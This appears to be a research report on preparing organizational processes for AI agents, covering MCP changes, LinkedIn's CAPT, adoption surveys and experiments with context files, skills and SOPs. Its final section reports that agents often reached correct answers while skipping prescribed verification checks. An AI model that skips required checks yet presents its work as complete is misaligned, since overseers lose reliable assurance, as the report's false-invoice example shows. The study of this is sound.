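The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its maintainers called it the largest revision since launch when they announced the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the previous version, a client using a remote server first exchanged introductory messages with it and could receive a session ID to include in every later request. A large company running many copies of a server to handle traffic had to send each client back to the same copy or make all the copies share a record of their sessions. The new version removes sessions and puts the information needed to interpret each request in the request itself, so any copy of the server can answer.

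Some tasks still require a server to keep information between calls. If the office pays its suppliers in batches, a `create_batch` tool can return an identifier, which the agent includes whenever it adds a payment. The maintainers have found that this often works better than sessions did, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another. But a model that confused two batches could add a payment to the wrong one. The specification advises servers to check the caller's permissions on every call, so that knowing a batch's identifier isn't enough to change the batch.

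Requests sent over a network now name the operation and the tool in their headers, which routing software reads first. This helps companies supervise agents from a central point. A company can send all its traffic through one gateway that blocks `schedule_payment` for everyone outside the finance department, without reading the rest of each message. Servers reject any request whose header doesn't match its contents, so a payment labelled as a look-up would fail.

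The maintainers also moved long-running work into an optional extension called Tasks. A server asked to reconcile a year's accounts can return a task number immediately, and the client checks back for the result. Other changes tighten authorization, which the maintainers say takes up most of developers' integration time.

Much of this breaks software written for earlier versions. Developers who relied on sessions have to redesign their servers, although a new policy requires at least twelve months between the decision to retire a feature and its removal. A firm that adopts MCP has fewer connectors to maintain but has to keep up with changes other people make to the standard.

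### LinkedIn's playbooks and tools

Like Yahoo, LinkedIn found that coding agents lacked information about its own services. In early 2025, it launched an MCP-based system called Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools (CAPT) to address this. ZenML's *Contextual Agent Playbooks and Tools* (2026), a summary of LinkedIn's own account, reports that more than 1,000 engineers used CAPT regularly by January 2026. LinkedIn chose MCP so that it could build one set of connections that any compatible agent could use.

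CAPT gives agents access to internal systems and a library of playbooks, which LinkedIn also calls skills. The systems include code search, logs, performance data, software release records and the company's data platforms. Each playbook contains its purpose, the inputs it needs, the relevant files and a sequence of instructions, so it closely resembles an SOP for agents. CAPT offers each playbook to the agent as a tool, so an agent can look for a procedure the same way it looks for a database query, and can combine several procedures in one task.

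One LinkedIn playbook covers removing unneeded code after an experiment, in which different users see different versions of a feature. Only a few specialists knew the experiment system well enough to do this safely, so other teams had to wait for them. The playbook combines the system's tools with code search and the specialists' instructions, so engineers who have never worked with the system can now have an agent do the clean-up.

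In another example, an agent investigates customers' problems. It reads the ticket's description, collects the relevant logs and classifies the issue. It then searches for similar incidents, identifies likely causes and points the engineer to the code most likely to be involved. It adds its findings to the ticket for the next person. Previously, an engineer had to gather this information by moving between the ticket system, logs, past incidents and code.

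Most MCP clients work best with a few dozen tools, but LinkedIn had hundreds. It first grouped them by purpose and let engineers choose which groups to load, but this failed when a task needed tools from several groups. CAPT now shows the agent only a small set of "meta-tools". One finds tools by a tag such as "logs" or "deployments", another retrieves a tool's definition, and a third runs the tool. The search makes a task take a few seconds longer, but it lets LinkedIn add thousands of tools without filling the context window.

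At LinkedIn, platform teams maintain the playbooks that everyone needs, while other teams keep their own in the repositories where they work and can add to them without a long review. CAPT records every use of a tool or playbook and whether it succeeded, so the company can see which procedures fail often and need revising.

In June 2026, Ajay Prakash, a senior engineer at LinkedIn, described how CAPT had spread beyond engineering (Prakash, 2026, *Context Engineering at LinkedIn*). He reported that product managers and data scientists used it to ask questions about the company's data in ordinary language instead of writing database queries. The abstract of his talk lists more than 500 skills written by staff. According to the published summary, there were more than 600 automated workflows, and CAPT had raised productivity by 20% with "zero loss in reliability".

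That summary doesn't define productivity or give the baseline for the 20%. The figures for single tasks are more specific but no better supported. LinkedIn reports that initially assessing an issue takes about 70% less time in many areas, and that teams get useful answers to data questions about three times as fast. ZenML notes that these numbers seem to come from particular uses, not controlled experiments. CAPT's records can show that a playbook ran successfully, but not how long the engineer would have taken without it. The early users may also have been those with the most to gain.

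The large and small figures could both be right. If engineers spent a tenth of their week assessing issues, cutting that time by 70% would save 7% of the week, and similar savings elsewhere could bring the total to 20%. LinkedIn would have to compare similar teams with and without CAPT to confirm this.

Other organizations may also find the system hard to copy. ZenML attributes much of the system's success to LinkedIn's well-developed internal systems, which other programs could already use. LinkedIn also invested heavily in building the connections and hundreds of playbooks, and a smaller firm might never recover such an investment.

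### Using the screen instead

The accounts office may not have systems like LinkedIn's. If its ledger dates from 1998 and has only screens and forms, an MCP server has no obvious way to reach it. With computer use, the agent can operate the ledger as a person would, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The host captures an image of the screen, the model decides where to click or what to type, and the host carries out the action. This repeats until the task is finished.

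If agents can do this reliably, organizations have to change less. The office could give the agent a login and leave the ledger alone, but it would still have to write down its practices. Whether the agent reads the landlord's invoice on a screen or receives it from a server, it won't find an order number or the reason for paying. Computer use can therefore replace much of the work of connecting systems, but little of the work of codifying practices.

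Screens contain some knowledge that a new MCP server might lack. The ledger's screens may warn clerks when a supplier's bank account has changed, or keep a button grey until someone approves the payment. An agent can read these hints too. Whoever writes a server has to reproduce them in its tool descriptions and error messages, and may forget some.

The disadvantage of screens is that they take more steps. Suppose, as an invented example, that an invoice takes five tool calls through MCP or fifty clicks and entries on the screen. If each call or action succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the task, the agent completes about 95% of invoices through MCP and 61% through the screen. A capable agent will narrow this gap by noticing and correcting many of its mistakes. The model also has to read a new image after each screen action, so the same invoice is likely to take longer and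 cost more.

An agent with a clerk's login can do anything the clerk can do, unless the ledger lets the office create a more restricted account. Through MCP, the office can limit the agent to two of the ledger's functions. It also gets a record of each tool call and its inputs, which an auditor can follow more easily than a list of clicks.

An office can combine the two methods. When Anthropic launched MCP, it supplied a server for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. If the ledger ran in a browser, a similar server could work its screens in the background and offer the agent a single `find_invoice` tool. The office might build such a server for payments it makes hundreds of times a month, but let the agent use the screen directly for a yearly form. The screen may also be the only choice when a software vendor refuses to let outside agents connect.

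## How many organizations have redesigned their processes for agents?

Nobody has a reliable count, partly because surveys of AI at work tend not to distinguish between using AI, scaling agents and redesigning processes. If a clerk in the accounts office has a chatbot draft a letter to a supplier, the office is using AI. If an agent handles the office's invoices every day, and not just in a trial, the office is scaling agents. The office has redesigned a process only if it has also changed the work, for example by rewriting the payment procedure or moving the approval limit into software. An office could scale an agent without redesigning anything by giving the agent the old four-sentence procedure and a clerk's login.

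Official statistics cover the use of AI fairly well. Most figures on agents and redesign come from consultancies that sell help with both.

### Using AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million American businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 19.8% had done so, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and around 14% in retail.

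Growth is harder to measure, because the Bureau changed the question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about AI "in any business function", which covers more office work. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites 9.7% for early August 2025, under the old wording. Some of the apparent doubling since then probably comes from the new question.

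The Bureau added further questions about AI from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of only about 10% for that period. Some 117,000 businesses responded, but even a sample that large would be biased if firms that use AI were more likely to answer. The paper also reports that 57% of the firms using AI had it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

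Other surveys give very different numbers. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) sets out four estimates for the United States in late 2025:

| What the estimate covers | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Members of the labour force who use generative AI | 41% |
| Firms that use generative AI, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Firms that use any AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

Weighting by employment makes a firm with 1,000 staff count a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. Large firms use AI more, so the weighted share is higher. But the weighted share in the Census data is only 32%, so most of the gap between 18% and 78% must have other causes, such as differences in the surveys' respondents and questions.

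Canada's official figure is close to the American one. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) draws on 9,251 responses from April and May 2026. It found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, up from 6.1% two years earlier. Another 40% said AI wasn't relevant to their business.

*The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey, puts regular use of AI at nearly nine in ten organizations. It draws on an online survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of these respondents, 36% worked for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, a size few businesses reach. McKinsey's percentages therefore describe its respondents' organizations, and are more useful for comparing groups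 or years than for estimating how common a practice is among all organizations.

### Scaling agents

McKinsey asked respondents how far their organizations were using AI agents in each business function. They chose between no use, experimenting, piloting and scaling. McKinsey defined agents as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to this report's definition.

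Among respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% reported scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% in 2025. The share for smaller organizations stayed at 22%. No more than about one in ten respondents were scaling agents in any particular function, excluding the small group who reported the largest gains from AI.

Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 American managers and executives between April and June 2026. All were directly involved in agents at organizations that were at least piloting them. Of these organizations, 42% were testing a few agents or had a few deployments, 43% were extending them across functions, and only 15% had many agents working together at scale. A separate Deloitte survey in 2025 found 38% of organizations piloting agents and 11% using them in production. The 11% and 15% figures are not comparable, because the 2026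 survey excluded organizations that had not begun piloting agents.

Neither official survey offers a good check on these numbers. In the Canadian data, 24.8% of businesses that used AI, or about 5% of all businesses, reported using large language models. Since agents run on language models, that would be the most that could be using agents to produce goods or services, but only if respondents knew what their software ran on, and they may well not have. A larger share of the businesses that used AI (28.2%) reported using "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that can include both modern agents and simple programs with scripted answers.

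### Redesigning processes

McKinsey also asked respondents whether their organizations had "fundamentally redesigned workflows" because of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the 92 "high performers" said yes, compared with one-quarter of the other 1,429 respondents. High performers are respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT) to AI and describe its value as significant.

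If the groups are combined without applying the survey's weights, a little over a quarter of respondents whose organizations use AI reported fundamentally redesigning work. This is probably the best single figure for redesign among large, international users of AI, but respondents decided for themselves what "fundamentally" meant. A company could answer yes if it had rebuilt one workflow out of hundreds, or if it had redesigned its work around a chatbot instead of an agent.

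Canadian evidence suggests that redesign is much rarer among businesses in general. Insurance Business' *Canadian insurers lead on AI uptake as overall business adoption lags* reports that 40% of businesses that had adopted AI had redesigned workflows, and 39% had trained their staff. The 40% figure probably comes from Statistics Canada's 2025 survey, since its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025) has a section on businesses "developing new workflows" after adopting AI. That year 12.2% of Canadian businesses used AI, so 40% of them would be about 5% of all businesses. "Developing new workflows" is also a weaker description than "fundamentally redesigned", and need not involve agents. The 2026 edition instead reports changes in training and staffing, which 44.4% of businesses using AI had made.

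Bonney, Breaux and Buffington (2024) found that many American firms developed new workflows to accommodate AI, along with training staff and buying cloud services, but this was before most firms could have used agents. The Census Bureau asks about workflow changes again in its latest supplement. At most about a fifth of American firms use AI by the Bureau's definition, so the share that have redesigned their processes for it can hardly be higher.

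Deloitte asked instead whether organizations were ready for agents. Only 16% of respondents called their business processes prepared, and 5% called them highly prepared. Among organizations with agents at scale, 46% called their processes prepared, nearly three times the overall share, although Deloitte says the gap "doesn't close with maturity". A single survey can't show whether these organizations improved their processes while scaling agents or found agents easier to scale because their processes were already orderly.

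Deloitte reports that many organizations put agents on top of existing processes, an approach it calls layering, but it gives no percentage. The reason seems to be money, because many firms want an investment to pay for itself within months and a redesign can take years. An AI architect at a healthcare company told the interviewers, "Today, we cannot do redesign. It is too expensive". Deloitte recognizes that layering is also useful, because it shows a firm where its processes and data cause trouble.

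In the same research, the leaders whom Deloitte interviewed named poorly documented and poorly understood processes as an obstacle, along with fragmented data and entrenched habits. Deloitte conducted only 20 interviews, too few to show how common the problem is. One energy company used documentation from an earlier round of automation when it mapped its finance processes for agents, so firms that documented their work for simpler software may have a head start.

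Respondents expected rapid change, with 31% predicting that at least half of their processes would be rebuilt around agents within two years and 74% predicting this within four. These forecasts are probably too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents whose organizations used AI expected it to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next survey 14% reported that it had.

### Whether redesign pays

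In 2025, 55% of the respondents McKinsey classed as high performers reported redesigning their processes, nearly three times the share among other respondents. The ratio was about the same in 2026. Tinkoff and colleagues take this as a lesson for other organizations. The correlation may well reflect some real benefit, but it is weak evidence that redesign produces success.

The same person gave both answers, and a manager who led a redesign has reason to think that it was fundamental and that it earned a lot of money. Few companies can calculate how much of their EBIT comes from AI, so the answer about EBIT is probably often a guess.

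Profiting from AI may also lead companies to redesign more of their work, since it gives them the money and confidence to do so. High performers were also twice as likely to report committed senior leaders and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, so good management could have produced both the redesign and the profits.

McKinsey's own numbers are another reason for caution. If about three-quarters of the 92 high performers and a quarter of the 1,429 other respondents had redesigned workflows, then roughly five out of six respondents who reported redesign were not high performers. From 2025 to 2026, more large organizations scaled agents, but the share of respondents attributing any EBIT to AI stayed at 37% and the share who were high performers stayed at about 6%. This doesn't refute the claim, because a redesign might take longer than a year to pay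 off.

Some support comes from researchers who don't sell redesign. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses census data, finds that firms that use AI more broadly and invest more in changing their operations report better commercial performance. This too is a correlation, and successful firms may simply have more to invest. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) notes that American public companies that adopted its enterprise products had more assets, employees and research spending than those that didn't.

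Following the same organizations over time would help. McKinsey has 552 respondents who completed both its 2025 and 2026 surveys, and it used them to check its employment figures. It could also compare organizations that redesigned workflows between the surveys with similar ones that didn't. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 69% of firms used AI but nearly nine in ten executives reported little measurable effect on productivity or employment.

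### What OpenAI's usage data measure

AI companies can see what their customers do, which avoids some of the problems with surveys. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user, the amount of text and code the models produce for each person. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In June 2026, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

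The gap is real, but a few heavy users can create it. Suppose two firms have 100 active users each. At the first, everyone uses a chatbot that produces 10,000 tokens a month per person. The second is identical except that seven developers run coding agents that produce a million tokens a month per developer. Its average is about eight times as high, although the other 93 people work the same way as those at the first firm. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, accounted for 64% of its enterprise customers' combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June, so heavy use of coding agents by a few people may explain part of the increase. Membership of the top 10% also changes from month to month.

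An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, reported a ratio of 3.5, up from 2 in April 2025. That edition measured "intelligence per worker", so its figures don't belong in the same series.

Data on skills are more relevant to this question. In a given week, 19% of active users at frontier firms used skills, compared with 3% at typical firms. For plugins, which can combine skills with connections to company systems, the shares were 21% and 9%. Someone had to write down a procedure before anyone could use it as a skill, so these figures at least reflect codification. They also suggest that codification has not gone far, since most active users even at frontier firms used no skills in a given week. Skill use also doesn't necessarily mean that a firm has redesigned a process, because a skill might contain only one person's preferred format for slides.

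### Context as a constraint

Appel and colleagues looked for signs that companies struggle to give models the information they need. They took a million transcripts from August 2025 in which customers' software had called Claude directly, and matched each to a task in O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American occupations. For each of roughly 2,000 tasks they calculated the average length of the input (instructions, documents and data) and of Claude's output. They then fitted a line to the logarithms:

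ln(output length) = constant + 0.38 × ln(input length)

Tasks with 1% more input therefore had about 0.38% more output on average, and tasks with twice the input had about 30% more. Customers pay for every token, so they have reason to send only the context a task requires. On this basis, Appel and colleagues suggest that access to information may limit complex uses of AI more than the models' abilities do. Their example is a sales strategy for an important customer, which depends partly on what account managers know but have never entered in any system.

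This hypothesis is sensible, but the 0.38 can't establish it, because the figure compares different tasks. Someone deciding whether to write down a procedure would want to know what happens when a company supplies more context for the same task, and the figure doesn't measure that. Input length also explains only about 29% of the variation in output length.

A longer output is not necessarily better, either. If the lease register showed that the landlord's invoice was correct, the right output might be a single tool call. Some transcripts also began partway through a session, so a long input could consist partly of earlier conversation. The sample contains only tasks that customers sent to Claude. If a firm gave up because the necessary knowledge was in someone's head, there would be no transcript, so the data could miss the most severe cases of the constraint that Appel and colleagues were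 looking for.

In a 2025 Deloitte survey, 48% of organizations said that making their data searchable was a challenge for automation with AI. This supports the same conclusion but does not settle it, because the finding concerns information that already exists as data and provides little evidence about unwritten knowledge.

The Economic Index edition on data from February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) does not update the estimate of the elasticity, but it does compare experienced users with newer ones. With controls for task, model and country, people who had used Claude for at least six months had a success rate, as judged by Claude, about four percentage points higher than that of newer users. They may have learned to provide better context, or people for whom Claude worked well may have been more likely to keep using it. According to the same edition, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits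 work into many small calls. As its share of traffic grows, the relation between input and output in a single call may change even if companies' access to context does not.

### Counts of files and servers

The counts of 60,000 open-source projects with AGENTS.md and 10,000 public MCP servers don't show how many organizations have redesigned their processes, though they look more concrete than survey answers. One company may publish fifty servers, and a hobbyist may write an AGENTS.md file for a personal project. Public counts may also miss internal systems such as LinkedIn's and Yahoo's, where much of the redesign takes place.

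A file or server is also weak evidence that work has changed. A team can generate a context file in a minute and never look at it again, and a software vendor can release a server that none of its customers connect to. Conversely, the accounts office could redesign a process by issuing the landlord a purchase-order number, and it would then need one fewer instruction.

### Public administrations

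There are hardly any figures for a city office like this one. The Census Bureau's survey covers businesses, and Deloitte's five industry groups don't include government. McKinsey has public-sector respondents, but it groups them with the social sector, and there were only about 80 of them. Its breakdown of agent use by industry leaves them out.

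## Do written procedures make agents more successful?

Written procedures help agents in some experiments and make no measurable difference in others. Researchers test this by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without written guidance. In these tests, context files have hardly changed how many tasks agents complete. Skills have raised success by about 17 percentage points on average, and a more precise standard operating procedure raised one model's success by 22 points. Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the guidance and the tasks.

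### Experiments with context files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on two sets of programming tasks. The first, SWE-bench Lite, is a standard collection of 300 real problems from 11 popular Python projects. None of these projects had a context file, so the agents worked either without one or with one that a model had written.

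The researchers, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, built the second set themselves. It has 138 tasks from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written context files, which allowed a three-way comparison. A task counted as solved if the code passed every test after the agent's changes. Because many small projects had vague problem reports and few tests, an AI agent wrote a standard description and tests for each task. The researchers reviewed both and corrected the tests for 25 tasks.

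On the less-known projects, the agents solved the following shares of the tasks:

| Model | No context file | Machine-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

The developers' files raised success by an average of 2.4 percentage points, but a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the files had no effect (p = 0.21). The experiment therefore can't distinguish a small benefit from none. Machine-written files lowered success by about 2 points on these projects and by half a point on the popular ones, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

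Agents scored about 4 points higher with the developers' files than with the machine-written ones (p = 0.038). But this was one of four comparisons, and the chance that at least one of four would look significant by luck is well above 5%.

The effect on cost was clearer. Machine-written files raised the cost of running the agents by about 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the less-known ones, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

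Costs rose because the agents followed the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents with context files also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from machine-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on the less-known projects and 16% on the popular ones, with no significant change in success. Similarly, if an accounts office told its agent to check every total twice, the work might take longer without changing any payments, unless some of the totals were wrong.

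Most of the context files described the project's layout, but these descriptions didn't help either. Agents with context files generally took about as many steps to reach the first file relevant to the task as agents without them. GPT-5.1 mini took more because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes several times, even though the text was already in its context window.

### A test with newer models

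In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude was given 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 was given 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under three conditions: with no context file, with the project's whole AGENTS.md in its context window, and with a set of pages on different topics that it could open when needed.

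Claude solved 53% of its tasks without a file and 56% under each of the other conditions. GPT-5.5 solved 59% without a file, 57% with AGENTS.md and 53% with the topic pages. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that a test of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

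Khatri examined four tasks that an agent had nearly solved and found that none failed because the agent was missing a fact about the project. One task called for code that renews a login token before it expires, but the agent wrote code that tries again after the login fails. An ordinary context file would not have prevented this poor design choice. Khatri then reran two of the four tasks on both agents, and the project's AGENTS.md never turned a failure into a success.

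One context file did seem to save time by warning that the project's full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes to run. Without the file, Claude ran all the tests an average of 3.7 times per attempt, compared with 2.4 with AGENTS.md and 1.7 with the topic pages. Its average working time fell from 45 minutes to about 34. This is weak evidence, because Khatri noticed it only after the experiment, in one agent on five tasks. But it is plausible, because an agent has no quick way to find out that the tests are slow.

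This example may also help explain why studies disagree about whether AGENTS.md files make agents more efficient. Khatri cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which the files made agents faster, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that they made agents more expensive. Warning an agent about a slow command saves work, while asking it for extra tests adds work, so the average effect could depend on which projects a study includes.

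Khatri suggests another explanation. A context file can affect the success rate only on tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Of the 15 tasks that both agents tried, 6 were of this kind for only one agent, so studies with different agents could reach different results on the same tasks. This is a sensible warning for anyone designing such a test, but it doesn't explain the earlier disagreement as well as Khatri thinks. That disagreement was mainly about cost, and only one of Gloaguen and colleagues' four agents was Claude-based, although Khatri describes them all that way.

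### Meta's objection

Meta rejects findings like these because the tests used well-known public code. If a model learned a project's conventions in training, a file that describes them adds nothing. Meta's engineers, however, work on private code that no outside model has seen.

Average success fell slightly with machine-written files even on the 12 less-known projects, which is partial evidence that models' familiarity with famous projects isn't the only reason the files didn't help. Most of the tasks were newer than the models' training data (83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for GPT-5.2). Gloaguen and colleagues found no consistent difference between these tasks and the older ones, so the models' memory of particular fixes can't explain the result.

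The models may still have known the projects in general, and they certainly knew Python. Lesser-known public projects also usually come with some documentation. To test whether the documentation mattered, Gloaguen and colleagues generated the context files, then deleted all other documentation and example code before running the agents. The generated files then raised success by an average of 2.7% across the three agents tested, and did better than the developers' files. Apparently, a summary helps an agent mainly when the agent can't read the original documents.

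This supports a narrower version of Meta's objection. Meta's new context files contain rules that its engineers had never documented, such as the ban on deleting identifiers marked "deprecated". Files with such rules should help agents more than files that describe folders.

The size of that benefit is unknown. The gain in the experiment without documentation was small, and Meta's evidence is a count of tool calls on six tasks. To settle the dispute, Meta would have to run a few hundred tasks on its private code with and without the files and report how many the agents completed correctly.

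### Experiments with skills

Skills have done much better in tests. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance, cybersecurity and office work. They estimate that most would take a human specialist one to four hours, and about a third longer. Each task has its own data, a folder of relevant skills, and a program that checks the result.

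People wrote the skills separately from the tasks, drawing on public sources or their own experience. Li and colleagues rejected skills that gave away the answer. The task instructions never named a skill, so the agent had to identify the right one from its description, as it would at work.

The study tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. Each combination attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without. With the skills, the average success rate rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1.

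On some tasks, the skills turned near-certain failure into usual success. In a cybersecurity task that required detecting network intrusions, agents never succeeded without the skills but succeeded in 81.5% of attempts with them. Li and colleagues found that the skills behind the ten largest gains tended to include working programs with tested settings, the quirks of a particular data source, or the exact format required for the result. Guidance on format partly teaches an agent how to satisfy the program that checks its work, although real employers also require specific formats.

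Across all its work, an organization should probably expect skills to add less than 16.6 points. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference, so their average applies to work for which expert guidance matters, and they didn't measure how much work is like that. They also gave agents skills suited to each task, whereas an agent in a large company may have to choose among hundreds. They didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't say exactly which part of a skill helped.

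Skills reduced success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method for a simple job or replaced a better method that the agent would have chosen itself. Others sent the agent to specialized software that it couldn't get working. The accounts office would make the first of these mistakes if it wrote a procedure for disputed invoices without telling the agent to skip it for ordinary ones.

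### Skills that agents write

An agent can also write its own skills before starting a task. In Li and colleagues' tests, this lowered success by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while human-curated skills raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same three models. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written. Writing them also took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated with confidence. A large gain seems unlikely because the agent can write down only what it already knows.

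Agents write much better skills if they can practise. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, describe a system in which one agent improves the skills that another agent uses:

1. The second agent attempts a task with the current skill, and a program scores the result.
2. The first agent reads the record of the attempt and works out what went wrong.
3. It writes one or two revised skills and tests them.
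4. A separate reviewer rejects any revision that makes no real change, that the second agent never opens, or that is unusable.
5. The first agent chooses a version to continue from or stops, after at most four revised skills in total.

The first agent's instructions for doing this are also a skill, which the system improved beforehand in the same way. The "∞" in the name refers to this double loop.

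Tao and colleagues tested the system on 83 SkillsBench tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model completed 45.5% of the tasks without skills, 42.9% with skills it had written without practice, 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with the optimized ones. When the system did not first improve its own instructions, the model completed 55.9%, about the same as with the human-curated skills. The optimized skills also beat the human-curated ones when they changed the model to GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5% against 61.2%) and when they used a different harness.

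The human-curated skills still outperformed the optimized skills in cybersecurity (68.6% versus 51.4%), natural science (67.1% versus 57.1%) and finance (37.8% versus 26.7%). The optimized skills did best in software, media and mathematics, though there were only five mathematics tasks. This may be because practice with a computer teaches more about programming than about laboratory work.

The optimizer also had an advantage in this comparison. The SkillsBench skills were written by people who had not watched an agent fail at the task, whereas the optimizer could read the agent's failures and try again. A human expert with the same opportunity might have improved the skills just as much. Optimization also takes a lot of compute, with an average of 8.7 million input tokens per skill.

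More importantly, the method requires a program that can check whether a result is correct. The accounts office could use the method to teach an agent to pay the bus-depot landlord, but only if someone had already programmed the checker to count an unpaid rent invoice as a failure. The optimizer could save the office the work of wording the instruction well, but someone would still have to know what the instruction should contain.

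### Experiments with standard operating procedures

Most offices' existing procedures are less precise than a skill. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Texas clinic's SOP for registering patients. It has two separate steps for verifying insurance information but doesn't explain how to do this or why staff should do it twice, which they presumably already know.

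SOP-Bench tests whether agents can carry out procedures of this kind. Its first edition had 1,811 tasks in ten areas, such as patient intake, customer service and the classification of dangerous goods. The team at Amazon gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a short description of each business process and had it draft the SOP, the data and the software tools. Human experts checked the drafts. The team then added ambiguities, irrelevant details and superfluous tools to make the procedures more realistic. The tools return prepared data and don't connect to a working business system.

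In 2025, Nandi and colleagues tested two types of agent, which completed only 27% and 48% of the tasks. When an agent had many more tools than it needed, it called a wrong one nearly every time. Scores have since risen. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) cite 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus on a later edition of the test.

Schabert and Peters also measured the effect of rewriting the SOPs in the formal style that Amazon recommends for agents, with keywords such as MUST and SHOULD. They gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 different versions of the same procedures in 12 areas:

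| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original SOP | 60.8% |
| Original SOP with a list of the tools | 61.5% |
| Formal SOP | 82.6% |

The keywords alone made almost no difference in early trials. A successful rewrite also named the exact tool and inputs for each step, gave thresholds for decisions, and explained what to do in unusual cases. For the accounts office, this suggests that changing "Large invoices need approval" to "Large invoices MUST have approval" would achieve little. The procedure also needs to define "large" as above €5,000 and name the tool that requests the approval.

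The gain of nearly 22 points may not carry over to a real office. Some of the ambiguity in the benchmark's procedures is deliberate, so a rewrite could remove artificial difficulties. Schabert and Peters also corrected the formal SOPs in four areas after pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for the test. A real office could likewise correct its procedures after watching an agent fail, but it should expect a smaller gain from its first draft.

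### Right answers without the checks

The final answer may not show whether an agent followed the procedure. Schabert and Peters recorded every tool call and counted an agent as following the procedure if it called at least half of the tools they expected for the task. They then counted the correct answers from agents that did not meet even this loose standard.

In Know Your Business tasks, an agent checks information about a company, much as a bank does before it accepts a business customer. Agents often answered these cases correctly without making the prescribed checks. When four models had the full formal standard operating procedure (SOP), each skipped the checks in between 31% and 49% of the cases it answered correctly. Kimi K2.5, for example, answered 71 of 90 cases correctly but skipped the checks in 34 of those 71. The models could often infer the answer from the case description,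 and the formal SOP made this easier because it spelled out the rules for the decision.

An ordinary accuracy score counts all 71 answers as successes, but the 34 unchecked ones are less valuable than they look. If the accounts office's agent stopped comparing bank accounts with the supplier register, it would still be right about every genuine invoice, and the office wouldn't notice the problem until the false invoice from the cleaning firm arrived.

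To prevent this, Schabert and Peters delivered the SOP one step at a time through an MCP server. The agent receives the first instruction, carries it out and reports the result, and only then does the server release the next one. They compared this with giving the agent the same formal SOP all at once, in 15,475 trials altogether:

| Model | Followed the SOP, all at once | Followed the SOP, step by step | Change in correct answers |
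|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

All four models followed the procedure more often, but the three more capable ones gave slightly fewer correct answers. In Know Your Business, correct answers without the checks almost disappeared. Kimi K2.5's total correct answers fell from 71 to 54, but the number with the checks rose from 37 to 54. DeepSeek V3.2's total fell from 73 to 35, and the number with the checks fell from 37 to 35.

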